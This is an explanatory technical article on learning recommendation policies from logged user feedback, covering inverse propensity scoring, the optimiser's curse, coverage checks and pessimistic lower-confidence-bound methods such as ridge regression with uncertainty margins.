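# Learning from logged user feedback with pessimistic reward estimates: conservative regression, pessimistic policy gradients and the risk of over-optimisation

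## Learning from recorded user feedback, and why the best-looking choice disappoints

Online services make many small choices for their users, such as which article to put at the top of the page, which song to play next, and which advertisement to show. Most services record what they showed and how the user responded. Off-policy learning, also called offline learning or batch learning from bandit feedback, means training a new decision rule on that record alone. The record already exists, whereas trying untested rules on real users costs money and can lose their goodwill. However, the record contains only the results of the old rule's choices, and a new rule is useful only if it makes different ones.

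### What the log contains

The *context*, c, is the information available to the system when it chooses, such as the user's history or the time of day. The *action*, a, is what the system shows. The *reward*, r, is a number that represents the user's response, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click, or the minutes spent watching. A *policy* π gives the probability π(a|c) of each action in each context. The *logging policy*, π₀, is the policy that was running while the data were collected, and the *propensity* is the probability with which it chose the recorded action. The *log* is the fixed record of contexts, actions and rewards. Many methods also need the propensities, exact or estimated, and *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) lists them among the requirements for testing off-policy methods.

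*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) describes how such a log is produced. In each round, a context and a reward for every possible action are drawn together. The policy sees only the context, picks an action, and then sees the reward for that action alone. For example, a news site that leads with a sports story learns whether the reader clicked on it, but not whether the same reader would have clicked on the election story. Researchers call this a contextual bandit problem, after the slot machine, whose payout a gambler learns only by pulling the lever. In supervised learning every training example includes the right answer, whereas here it includes only the score of one answer, which may have been a poor one.

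The bandit framing also assumes that each decision is independent, so what a user sees today has no effect on who turns up tomorrow or what they want. Jeunen and Goethals (2023) adopt this assumption in *Pessimistic Decision-Making for Recommender Systems* because it greatly simplifies learning, but they acknowledge that it can be limiting.

The quantity to maximise is the value of a policy, meaning the average reward it would earn if the service deployed it:

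V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a|c) · r(a,c) ]

Here r(a,c) is the true expected reward of action a in context c, and the outer average is over contexts. We don't know r(a,c), so the policy we choose depends on how we estimate V(π) from the log.

### Two estimates of a policy's value

The *direct method* starts by fitting a reward model r̂(a,c), a regression that predicts the reward of an action in a context. It then averages the predictions over what the new policy would do in each of the n recorded contexts:

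Direct-method estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|cᵢ) · r̂(a,cᵢ)

The policy that maximises this estimate always chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, so in practice the direct method means fitting a regression and showing whatever scores highest.

*Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) does without a reward model. It reweights the rewards that the log actually contains:

IPS estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ · π(aᵢ|cᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|cᵢ)

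The ratio is the *importance weight*. If the logging policy showed an item 2% of the time and the new policy would always show it, each record of that item counts 50 times, to make up for the 49 times in 50 that the logging policy showed something else.

The two estimates go wrong in different ways. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias of the direct method equals the reward model's average error over the actions that the new policy takes. But the reward model is trained on the actions that the logging policy took, so it can fit the log very well and still be badly wrong on the new policy's actions. The direct method does have low variance, because once the model is fixed, its variance doesn't depend on the propensities or the noise in individual rewards.

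IPS has no bias when the propensities are right and the logging policy gave some probability to every action the new policy might take, but it can have high variance. One term in the variance formula that Dudík and colleagues derive is the squared expected reward multiplied by (1−p)/p, where p is the propensity. That fraction is 1 at p = 0.5 and 49 at p = 0.02. They compared the estimates on nine public classification datasets, which they turned into bandit data by revealing the loss for one randomly chosen label per example. IPS was unbiased, as the theory predicts, while the direct method with a linear model had a much larger bias. They also propose the *doubly robust* estimate, which starts from the direct method and adds an importance-weighted correction for the model's errors on the logged records. It is unbiased if either the reward model or the propensities are correct.

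A reward model with low average error can still badly overestimate the choice it ranks highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as a setting goes from 0 to 0.98, then falls back to 0 as the setting reaches 1. The log covers every setting equally often, with no noise and unlimited data. A straight line through the origin fits this log with a mean squared error of about 0.007. The line is highest at a setting of 1, where it predicts 0.99 but the true outcome is 0. Splitting the data and fitting a separate evaluation model on the second half does not help, because both halves yield the same line.

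A more flexible model has the same problem, because on finite data it needs regularisation (a penalty that shrinks estimates towards zero), which biases the estimates where the log has little data. Bastani and colleagues also simulated placing refugees among 43 locations, with employment as the reward, and built the simulation so that no placement policy could do better than a random one. The direct method still estimated gains of around 60%. Model-based evaluation of this kind is common. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported an improvement from a policy learned from data, 53 relied on it, and 35 of those evaluated the policy with the same model that had produced it.

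### Softmax policies, policy gradients and KL divergence

Instead of fitting a reward model and picking its favourite, one can train the policy itself. The usual form is a *softmax* policy, which gives every action a score f(a,c) and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a|c) = exp f(a,c) / Σ_b exp f(b,c)

A higher score means a larger probability, and no probability ever reaches zero.

*Policy gradient* training changes the parameters behind the scores in small steps, each in the direction in which an estimate of the policy's value rises fastest. For the IPS estimate that direction is

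(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ · wᵢ · ∇ log π(aᵢ|cᵢ)

where wᵢ is the importance weight. A step pulls the policy towards each logged action in proportion to its reward times its weight. If training begins at the logging policy, all the weights are 1. The weight on a rare, rewarded action then grows as the policy moves towards it, up to a limit of one divided by the propensity, so a handful of lucky records can come to steer the whole run.

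*KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a|c) · log( π(a|c) / π₀(a|c) )

averaged over contexts. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy puts more probability on actions that the logging policy seldom took. Swapping the two policies gives a different number, so the order matters.

### A log of 102 impressions

Jeunen and Goethals illustrate the problem with a log small enough to check by hand. The example does not involve context. It has three actions, called A, B and C here, and 102 impressions (times the system showed something).

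| Action | Impressions | Clicks | Propensity | Raw click rate | Posterior mean, Beta(1,3) prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 0.069 | 0.429 | 0.364 |
| C | 93 | 33 | 0.912 | 0.355 | 0.351 |

A easily has the highest raw click rate. IPS also estimates a click rate of 0.500 for the policy that always shows A, because it averages a single clicked record with a weight of 51 over 102 impressions. Importance weighting corrects for how often the logging policy chose A, but not for the uncertainty of relying on only two impressions. The logging policy earned 37 clicks in 102 impressions, a rate of 0.363, so switching to A appears to improve the click rate by 38%. One more impression of A without a click would cut its raw rate to 0.333 and move it from first place to last.

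A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, a distribution over click rates held before looking at the log. The Beta(1,3) prior acts as if each action had already received four impressions and one click, so the prior mean is 25%. The posterior mean is then the number of clicks plus 1, divided by the number of impressions plus 4. With this estimate, A falls to last place and B now leads.

B's lead over C is only 0.013, and small changes to the method reverse it. A Beta(2,6) prior has the same mean of 25% as the original prior but counts as eight earlier impressions instead of four, and it puts C first with 0.347 against 0.333 for B. Ranking by the peak of the posterior instead of its mean also puts C first, even with the original prior. Jeunen and Goethals label the rule that picks B "MAP", the name for choosing by the peak, but the ranking they report uses posterior means. They argue that C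 is the safe choice, and a lower confidence bound, which is an estimate minus a margin for uncertainty, selects it.

KL divergence measures how much each option differs from the logging policy. It is 0.09 for always showing C, 2.68 for always showing B, and 3.93 for always showing A.

### The optimiser's curse

What happened to A in this example is part of a general pattern. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. An option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its error happened to be positive, so the errors of chosen options tend to be positive. This effect is also called the winner's curse.

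*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a three-line proof. Call the option with the highest estimate W and the option that is truly best T. The disappointment is the estimate of W minus the true value of W. Because the true value of W is at most that of T, the disappointment is at least the estimate of W minus the true value of T. Because the estimate of W is at least that of T, this difference is at least the estimate of T minus the true value of T, which averages zero because the estimate of T is unbiased. The average disappointment therefore cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever there is some chance of picking the wrong option.

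The expected disappointment grows with the number of options and shrinks as their true values move further apart. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options of equal true value whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations of the estimates with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. With three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and with a spacing of two it is 0.21. The original 2006 paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for those two cases, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected as much too low because of an error in their simulation. Competing recommendations tend to have very similar click rates, so they are close to the equal-value case, where the expected disappointment is largest.

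A reward model's errors do less harm when it overstates every action's reward by the same amount, because the ranking is unaffected and the best action is still chosen. *Post-decision disappointment* is the predicted reward of the chosen actions minus the reward they actually obtain. Subtracting a constant from all the predictions can bring its average to zero without improving any decision, again because the ranking stays the same. Disappointment is therefore a useful warning sign, but removing it is not the goal.

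Two things make the curse worse in a log of user feedback, and the first is a large set of actions. Suppose that every item in a catalogue has a true click rate of 0.35, and that some items have been shown only twice. The chance that one of these items was clicked both times is about 12%. With ten of them, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 73%. With fifty it is 99.9%, so the item with the highest raw click rate will almost certainly be one with very little data.

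The other is a logging policy that is close to deterministic. Deployed systems show what they already rate highly, so their logs contain many records of a few actions and few of the rest. The standard error of a click rate of 0.35 is 0.05 after 93 impressions and 0.34 after two. When the errors differ that much, the action with the highest estimate tends to be one with few records. Collecting more data under the same policy may not help. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove this with two actions whose true mean rewards are 1 and 0, and with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 on each reward. The log records the bad action once and the good action every other time. Choosing the action with the higher average then loses at least 0.075 in expected reward however long the log becomes, and close to 0.16 for a very long log,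 because the single record of the bad action stays just as noisy. The chosen action can therefore earn less than the best one, as well as less than its estimate.

Jeunen and Goethals measured the effect in RecoGym, a simulator of users browsing a shop and clicking on recommendations, where the true click probabilities are known. Each training log held about 800,000 impressions. With 250 actions and a logging policy that showed only items the user had already looked at, choosing the action with the highest estimate produced a click rate of 1.6%, 5.2 percentage points below what the model had predicted for its choices. The click rate fell short of the prediction under every logging policy they tried, including a uniformly random one. The problem is hard to catch in offline checks because the reward models predicted slightly too few clicks on the logged data as a whole, and the overestimates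 were concentrated in the actions that the new policy chose.

In advertising, such errors cost money. An advertiser that chooses its ad with the highest estimated click probability, then bids that estimate times the value of a click, will on average bid more than the impression is worth. Because the exchange awards the slot to the highest bidder, the winning bid is even more likely to be based on an overestimate.

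Smith and Winkler propose treating the estimates as noisy, combining them with a prior and choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. If the prior and the noise model are right, the expected disappointment is zero. Jeunen and Goethals accept the theorem but doubt that it helps much here, because nobody can check whether a reward model is unbiased for actions that rarely appear in the log. A slightly stronger prior changes the top choice from B to C, which suggests that they are right to worry.

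Switching from the direct method to IPS does not remove the winner's curse. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, point out that an estimate can be unbiased for every policy fixed in advance and still be too high for the policy selected by maximising it. Testing the selected policy by IPS on held-out records gives an unbiased estimate of its value, but the test comes after the selection and does not improve the policy.

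### Over-optimisation, and why pessimism suits a fixed log

Choosing the action with the highest estimated reward is a crude form of optimisation. Gradient training does the same thing gradually, and the harm builds up during training. Suppose that in the three-action example the true click rates are 0.30 for A and 0.35 for both B and C. A softmax policy that starts at the logging policy and follows the gradient of the IPS estimate will end up showing A almost always. Its estimated value rises from 0.363 to 0.500, while its true value falls from 0.349 to 0.300. This is *over-optimisation*, which means raising the estimated reward so far that the true reward stops rising or starts to fall. The training curve does not show the problem because it plots only the estimate.

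*Pessimism* is a family of methods that choose actions using deliberately low estimates of their value, with larger reductions where there is less data. The reductions must vary because lowering every estimate equally would not change any choice. The most direct method subtracts a margin from each predicted reward, and capping the importance weights has a related effect on policies trained with IPS. The drawback is that pessimism can reject a good action for lack of data. Two impressions are too few to rule out A as the best of the three actions, but a pessimistic rule will still pass it over.

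The standard advice for bandit algorithms is instead optimism in the face of uncertainty. An upper confidence bound algorithm adds a margin to each estimate and picks the action with the highest plausible value. In Jeunen and Goethals's example, upper bounds rank the actions B, A, C, which puts last the action that a lower confidence bound puts first. Optimism suits these algorithms because they learn *online*, updating on the result of each choice before making the next one. An online system that overrates A shows A, and if the true rate is 0.30, there is a 70% chance that the next impression brings no click and drops A's raw rate below that of C. Overestimates therefore lead the system to collect the data that correct them, whereas a system that wrongly rules out a good action stops showing it and never collects the data that would reveal the mistake.

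With a fixed log, the system still shows the action it overrates, but no correction arrives until somebody collects a new log and retrains. If that happens once a week, and the service handles a million impressions in between, choosing A, with a click rate of 0.30, over C, with a rate of 0.35, loses about 50,000 clicks. Chen and colleagues note that the online algorithm adds a bonus to encourage exploration, while the offline one subtracts a penalty to guard against overestimation.

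Most real services fall between the two cases. Jeunen and Goethals suggest that the deciding factor is the delay between taking an action and learning its result, which is zero for a truly online system and infinite for a fixed log. They cite work on music recommendation with delayed feedback, in which a strategy that started from pessimistic priors and chose by random draws from the posterior did better than purely optimistic ones. The random draws keep some exploration going.

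## Checking whether the log can support a new policy

How well a log can support a new policy depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the log samples the actions that policy would take. The same log can therefore be a good basis for one policy and useless for another. Four checks, done in order, give a fair picture of coverage before training starts. They assume that users still respond as they did when the service collected the log.

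### Recorded or estimated propensities

The serving system computes a probability for each action before it draws one, and the simplest arrangement is to write that number into the log. Many logs lack it. The usual repair is to train a classifier that predicts the logged action from the context, and to use its predicted probability π̂₀ in place of π₀. If the predictions are wrong, the IPS estimate on a long log settles, in each context, at

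Σₐ π(a|c) · r(a,c) · π₀(a|c) / π̂₀(a|c)

so each action's reward is multiplied by the ratio of its true propensity to its estimated one. An estimate that is too low by 0.01 hardly matters for an action with a propensity of 0.50, whose reward grows by 2%. For an action with a propensity of 0.02, the same error doubles the reward.

In one test that needs only the log, each record that shows a given action counts as 1/π̂₀ and every other record counts as 0. The average should be close to 1, both over the whole log and within groups such as new users. An average of 2 means the classifier estimates the action's propensity at about half its true value.

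This test can miss two faults. First, the logging policy may have used information that the log does not record, such as an editor's manual choice. The people who saw an item then differ from those who did not in ways that nobody can adjust for. Second, if the old system was deterministic, a classifier will often still produce smooth probabilities, perhaps 3% for an item that the system would never have shown in that context. These probabilities hide the problem that the next check is meant to detect.

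### Actions with zero propensity

IPS becomes biased when the new policy might take an action with a propensity of zero. Such an action never appears in the sum, so IPS treats its reward as zero. The effect on training depends on how the rewards are coded. If a click is 1 and no click is 0, zero is the worst possible reward, and training moves away from unsupported actions. If a click is 0 and no click is −1, zero is the best possible reward, and training moves towards actions with no data. Softmax policies give every action some probability, so this problem arises whenever the logging policy gave any action a probability of zero.

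An action can be missing from the log even if its propensity is above zero. With a propensity of 0.001, it has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 records. A longer log would probably contain it, whereas an action with zero propensity will never appear in any log from that policy. The system's eligibility rules can show which case applies.

If the log does not cover an action, the few remedies are to forbid the new policy from taking it, trust a reward model to extrapolate from similar items, or collect new data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) mentions that services often add a small amount of uniform random choice for this purpose. If the system picks uniformly among K actions with probability ε, every propensity is at least ε/K. With 250 actions and ε = 0.05, this lower bound is 0.0002. The log then supports every action, but an importance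 weight can still reach 5,000.

### Importance weights and effective sample size

In Jiang and Xie's error bound for IPS, the number of records needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. That weight may belong to a single freak record, so a summary of all the weights is more informative. The *effective sample size* is

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

It equals n when all the weights are the same and falls to 1 when one record carries everything. Roughly, it is the number of records collected under the new policy itself that would give an equally precise estimate. The three-action log of the previous section had 2 impressions of A, 7 of B and 93 of C. For five possible policies it gives:

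| New policy | Largest weight | Average weight | n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 51 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Half A, half C | 25.5 | 1.00 | 7.8 |
| 10% A, 20% B, 70% C | 5.1 | 1.00 | 62.6 |
| Always C | 1.10 | 1.00 | 93 |
| 60% C, 40% D (never logged) | 0.66 | 0.60 | 93 |

For the policy that shows A half the time and C the other half, the weights are 25.5 on each of the two records of A and 0.548 on each of the 93 records of C. The weights sum to 102 and their squares sum to about 1,328, so n_eff is 102²/1,328, or 7.8. The 102 records therefore give about as much information about this policy as eight equally weighted records would.

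The last row shows that n_eff can be misleading. n_eff is high there because the records used all have the same weight, yet 40% of the policy's choices fall on an action with no data. The average weight reveals this problem because it should be close to 1 but is 0.60, the share of the policy's choices that the log covers.

The required n_eff depends on the gain one hopes to detect. At a click rate of 0.35, the standard error is about √(0.35 × 0.65 / n_eff), or 0.05 when n_eff is 100. If the hoped-for gain is 0.01, reducing the standard error to half of that, 0.005, requires an n_eff of about 9,100.

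Effective sample size, n_eff, is roughly n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, Σₐ π(a|c)²/π₀(a|c) − 1, averaged over contexts. This follows because the divergence equals the variance of the importance weights, an identity that *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) uses in its analysis. For always showing A, χ² is 50, so n_eff is 102/51 = 2, as in the table. Training usually increases the divergence, so n_eff is worth computing at intervals during the run as well as at the end.

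The formula also assumes that records are independent, but successive impressions to the same user are not. For plain averages of correlated records, Girard and colleagues use a separate correction that replaces the number of records, n, with n(1−ρ)/(1+ρ), where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring records. At ρ = 0.9, 500 records count as about 26 independent ones. In their simulation of a choice among 500 options with correlated records, penalising each average according to its variance and corrected count led to clearly better choices than using the averages alone.

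### Why pessimism needs less coverage

These checks measure how well the log covers one policy at a time. The method for choosing among policies determines which ones the log must cover, and a short proof shows why.

Suppose that every estimate r̂(a) is within b(a) of the true expected reward r(a). Let a* be the best action and â the action with the highest lower confidence bound, r̂(a) − b(a). Then

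r(a*) ≤ r̂(a*) + b(a*)
= [r̂(a*) − b(a*)] + 2b(a*)
≤ [r̂(â) − b(â)] + 2b(a*)
≤ r(â) + 2b(a*)

The outer steps use the error bound, and the third line holds because â has the highest lower bound. Choosing by LCB therefore loses at most 2b(a*). Now let g be the action with the highest plain estimate, which is the greedy choice:

r(a*) ≤ r̂(a*) + b(a*) ≤ r̂(g) + b(a*) ≤ r(g) + b(g) + b(a*)

The greedy loss can be as large as b(a*) + b(g), and g may be any action, including one with a single record. Greedy choice is safe only if the log covers every action that might have the highest estimated reward, which theorists call all-policy coverage. Pessimism needs single-policy coverage, meaning enough records of the actions that one good policy takes.

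That policy need not be the best one. The same steps work with any action a in place of a*, so the LCB choice is at most 2b(a) worse than a. If the log hardly contains the best action but covers the second best well, the rule still does nearly as well as the second best. With contexts, the argument applies in each context separately. Jiang and Xie also present an algorithm by Jin, Yang and Wang that extends the argument to sequences of decisions, where the loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the path the comparison policy would take.

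Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, turn this into a statement about the size of the log. In a bandit problem whose contexts follow the same distribution in the log and in use, their coefficient C* is the largest importance weight that the best policy would have. If there is only one context, C* is one divided by the propensity of the best action, which then has about N/C* of the N records. Chen and colleagues give a version with explicit constants for K actions and reward noise of standard deviation 1. With probability at least 1−δ, and N at least 8C* log(2/δ),

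loss of the LCB choice ≤ 4 √( C* · log(4K/δ) / N )

With ten actions, 100,000 records and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.046 if the logging policy chose the best action half the time, and 0.23 if it did so 2% of the time. Lowering the bound from 0.23 to 0.046 would take a log 25 times as long. Going from ten actions to a thousand raises the bound by only 30%. Nobody can compute C* beforehand, because the best policy is unknown, but the LCB rule doesn't use it. One can instead compute n_eff for a specific policy that one would be content to match.

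When coverage is good, copying the logging policy's most frequent action can beat pessimism. Rashidinejad and colleagues show this for a single-context problem where the logging policy chose the best action more than half the time. If it did so 80% of the time, their bound on the expected loss from copying is about 2 in 10 billion after 100 records. Copying fails completely when the share is below half, and no single setting of the LCB margin achieves the best possible rate both above and below that threshold. But with two or more contexts, LCB comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate at every level of coverage.

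### Two actions, one of them logged once

In Chen and colleagues' two-action example, only one of the log's N records is of the bad action. The good action's average reward is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1/(N−1), and the bad action's single recorded reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The greedy rule picks the bad action when its single reward exceeds the good action's average, which happens with probability Φ(−√((N−1)/N)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 24% for two records and 17% for ten, and it approaches 15.9% as N grows.

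Chen and colleagues use a margin of √(2 log(4K/δ)/n) for an action with n records. With N = 100 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.19 for the bad action and 0.32 for the good one. The bad action is now chosen only if its single record exceeds the good action's average by at least 2.87, which has a probability of about 6 in 100,000.

The picture changes if the means are swapped, so that the lone record belongs to the better action. These are the error rates of three rules on a log of 100 records:

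| Rule | Worse action logged once | Better action logged once |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate (greedy) | 16% | 16% |
| Highest lower bound (pessimistic) | 0.006% | 97% |
| Highest upper bound (optimistic) | 97% | 0.006% |

### Is pessimism really the better rule?

The symmetry of that table is the core of an objection by Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They fix how often the log contains each action, let the true rewards be anything between 0 and 1, and judge a rule by its worst expected loss. No rule can have a worst case below the order of 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of records of the rarest action. They then consider rules that add α/√n to each action's average, where n is the number of records of that action, and pick the highest total. Such a rule is pessimistic if α is negative, greedy if it is zero and optimistic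 if it is positive. As long as α is within the usual width of a confidence interval in either direction, all of these rules have a worst case of that same order, apart from a logarithmic factor. This standard, called minimax optimality, therefore gives no reason to prefer one of them over another.

Xiao and colleagues prove that for each rule there is some problem on which its loss is larger, by an arbitrarily large factor, than that of another minimax-optimal rule, so no rule does nearly as well as possible on every problem. In their simulations with 100 actions, pessimism performed best when the logging policy concentrated on the best or tenth-best action, while optimism performed best when the policy rarely showed the top actions and showed the rest evenly.

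They do offer two reasons to prefer pessimism. One is that the conditions under which it fails are rarer. Pessimism needs many records of just one good action, whereas optimism needs many records of every action worse than some good one. Suppose that the log contains a random subset of m out of k actions in unlimited numbers and each of the others once. The loss bound for pessimism is then lower than the bound for optimism with probability at least 1 − m!(k−m)!/k!. This is one half when one of two actions is well covered, and 99.6% when five of ten are. The formula compares bounds rather than actual losses, but in simulations pessimism also did best on a share of problems that approached 1 as the number of actions grew. A decent logging policy would favour pessimism further, because it shows the better actions more often than random selection would.

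The other reason comes from a different criterion, in which Xiao and colleagues divide a rule's loss by the difficulty of the problem. They define difficulty as the error of a good estimator of the best action's value when the best action is already known. This ratio stays below a constant times √log N on all problems for pessimism, but can exceed that order without limit for greedy and optimistic choice. The criterion is so similar to the 2b(a*) bound that using it to justify pessimism is nearly circular, and Xiao and colleagues present it only as a characterisation of pessimism. It still gives a usable test: pessimism suits a log that would be good enough to estimate the best policy's value if we knew which policy that was.

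Rashidinejad and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion because they take the worst case over a narrower set of problems, those in which the best action's propensity is at least 1/C*. Within that set, the greedy rule can lose almost 0.3 in expected reward on a log of 500 records or more, even when the best action makes up over 90% of the log. LCB has the best possible worst case, up to a logarithmic factor, when C* is 2 or more. The disagreement is therefore about whether to assume that the old system showed good actions reasonably often. That seems a fair assumption for a service that people had already tuned, but it is a poor one for a catalogue full of new items, where the best item may be one that hardly anyone has seen.

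A Bayesian objection to pessimism is that policies should be judged by their average loss rather than their worst case. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that no policy has a lower loss, averaged over the prior and the possible logs, than choosing the action with the highest posterior mean reward. The proof works because that action has the highest expected reward in each context, given the data. The result depends on having the right prior, as does Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimiser's curse.

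### Return and regret

Even someone who wants a cautious rule must decide what to be cautious about. An LCB guards against a low value, or *return*. A team that is replacing an existing rule may care more about *regret*, the amount by which the new policy falls short of some baseline. Suppose that two sets of true rewards fit the log equally well, and that the policies would earn the following:

| Policy | Value under rewards 1 | Value under rewards 2 | Lowest value | Largest shortfall against baseline |
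|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| P | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| Q | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Maximising the lowest value selects Q, which may earn 0.07 less than the baseline, while minimising the largest shortfall selects P, which beats the baseline by 0.02 in both cases. The two aims can select different policies when P and the baseline depend on the same poorly recorded action. Uncertainty about that action lowers the bound on P's value but cancels out of the difference between P and the baseline. If the baseline is the logging policy, a long log gives an accurate estimate of its value, so regret becomes a known constant minus return and both aims select the same policy.

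Jiang and Xie make a similar point about regret against the best policy. Suppose that one action's true reward lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another's between 0.3 and 0.7. The first has the higher lower bound, but the worst-case regret is 0.3 for both. Choosing between them by a coin toss halves the worst-case regret to 0.15, but lowers the guaranteed return from 0.4 to 0.35. A rule that always shows the action with the highest LCB cannot produce that mixture.

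### Weak coverage in simulation

Girard and colleagues tested how much pessimism helps when coverage is poor. Their method, Online Pessimistic Policy Learning (O2PL), caps the importance weights and adds a penalty that grows with the variance of the capped weights. They designed it for continual updating but also trained it on fixed logs with the Open Bandit Pipeline, an open-source library. They used simulated tasks, including one with weak coverage and one with a misspecified reward model, and tasks built from classification datasets. They compared O2PL with an importance-weighted classifier, the direct method and a doubly robust method, training all four on the same log and scoring each by the exact value of the resulting policy. O2PL did especially well under weak coverage and misspecification.

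A separate simulation varied only coverage. The logging policy followed a sharply peaked softmax with probability 1−ε and otherwise chose uniformly among the K actions, so lowering ε lowered the floor ε/K on every propensity. With ten actions, ε = 0.1 gives a floor of 0.01 and no weight above 100. All the methods got worse as the floor fell. O2PL performed best throughout, and its lead was clearest at moderate floors, where capping stabilises the estimate without discarding much of the log.

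Girard and colleagues plot these results without printing the values, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The competing methods also differ from O2PL in more than pessimism, so it is hard to attribute the results to the penalty alone. When the floor was extremely small, the problem was difficult for every method. In that case, a little more random exploration in the next log would probably help more than a better training method.

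## Subtracting uncertainty from a reward regression

The loss bound for choosing by LCB takes the margin of each action as given. To apply the rule, one needs a reward model that produces a margin along with each prediction. In the three-action log this is easy. With the Beta(1,3) prior, an action with k clicks in n impressions has the posterior Beta(k+1, n−k+3), whose standard deviation can serve as the margin:

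| Action | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beta(2,4) | 0.333 | 0.178 | 0.155 |
| B | Beta(4,7) | 0.364 | 0.139 | 0.225 |
| C | Beta(34,63) | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.302 |

C now ranks first by a wide gap. The size of the margin hardly matters, because any margin above 0.145 standard deviations puts C ahead of B. The prior matters less too. C also ranks first under the Beta(2,6) prior, which reversed the order of B and C when we ranked by posterior mean.

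Counting clicks separately for each action works only when there is no context. In a real log, few contexts occur more than once, so the model has to generalise from similar ones, and the margin it subtracts for uncertainty has to reflect how many similar contexts the log contains.

### The procedure for ridge regression

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. It has exact formulas for both the posterior mean and the posterior covariance of the coefficients. *Pessimistic Decision-Making for Recommender Systems* applies it to a shop with K items as follows:

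1. Describe each user by a vector c with one entry per item, giving that item's share of the products the user has looked at.
2. For each action a, take the records in which the system showed a, and compute the K × K matrix Mₐ = Σᵢ cᵢcᵢ' + λI, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Invert it to get Σ̂ₐ = Mₐ⁻¹, which measures the uncertainty about the coefficients of a.
4. Compute the posterior mean of the coefficients, θ̂ₐ = Σ̂ₐ · Σᵢ cᵢrᵢ, from the same records.
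5. When a user with vector c arrives, show the action with the highest value of

LCB(a,c) = c'θ̂ₐ − α √(c'Σ̂ₐc)

The number α sets the degree of pessimism, and α = 0 gives ordinary ridge regression. The procedure doesn't use propensities, so it also works on logs that lack them.

The general form of this bound is x'θ̂ − α√(x'Σ̂x), where x describes the context and the action together. In the shop, x has K² entries, with one block of K per action. The block for the action shown contains c, and the other blocks contain zeros. With 250 items this means 62,500 coefficients and a covariance matrix of 3.9 billion entries, or about 31 gigabytes. But each record involves the coefficients of only one action, so the matrix to be inverted is zero outside K blocks along its diagonal, and each block can be inverted separately. The work of inverting a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its width, so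 the 250 small inversions take about 1/62,500 of the work of the single large one.

Suppose that every user has looked at exactly one product. The square root is then 1/√(n+λ), where n is the number of times the system showed action a to users who had looked at the same product. If λ = 1 and the system showed a saucepan 899 times to people who had looked at frying pans and 3 times to people who had looked at bicycles, the saucepan's margin is α/30 for the first group and α/2 for the second. The same item can therefore be a safe choice for one group and a risky one for another. An item that the system never showed to a group gets an estimate of zero and the largest possible margin, α/√λ, so it ranks last for that group.

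The clicks do not enter Σ̂ₐ, so the margin depends only on what the system showed to whom. In the Bayesian interpretation of ridge regression, the posterior covariance is Σ̂ₐ multiplied by the variance of the noise in the rewards. Jeunen and Goethals leave that variance out of their formula, so α is not a number of posterior standard deviations. For clicks, the standard deviation of the noise is about 0.48 at a click rate of 0.35 and 0.13 at a click rate of 0.016. The largest value they tried, α = 0.45, would therefore amount to a little under one posterior standard deviation at the higher click rate and about 3.6 at the lower one. An α that works for one service may not suit another with a different click rate.

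### When the margins are equal

Subtracting the same margin from every action's predicted reward reduces post-decision disappointment but leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

Ridge margins are nearly equal across actions when the system has shown each action about equally often to the same mix of users, as happens with uniform random logging. Before building a pessimistic policy, one can therefore score recent contexts with and without the margin and count how often the top action changes. If it rarely changes, the margin cannot make much difference to clicks.

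### The RecoGym experiments

The original evidence for this method in recommendation comes from RecoGym, the shop simulator in which Jeunen and Goethals measured the optimiser's curse. Each training log came from 10,000 simulated users, and each tested policy then served another 10,000. With probability 1−ε, the logging policy drew an item in proportion to the user's past views, and otherwise uniformly at random. Jeunen and Goethals tried five values of ε from 0 to 1 and catalogues of 10, 25, 50, 100 and 250 items, running each combination five times. They chose λ by the prediction error on a held-out fifth of the log. In a second set of experiments, they also varied the size of the log.

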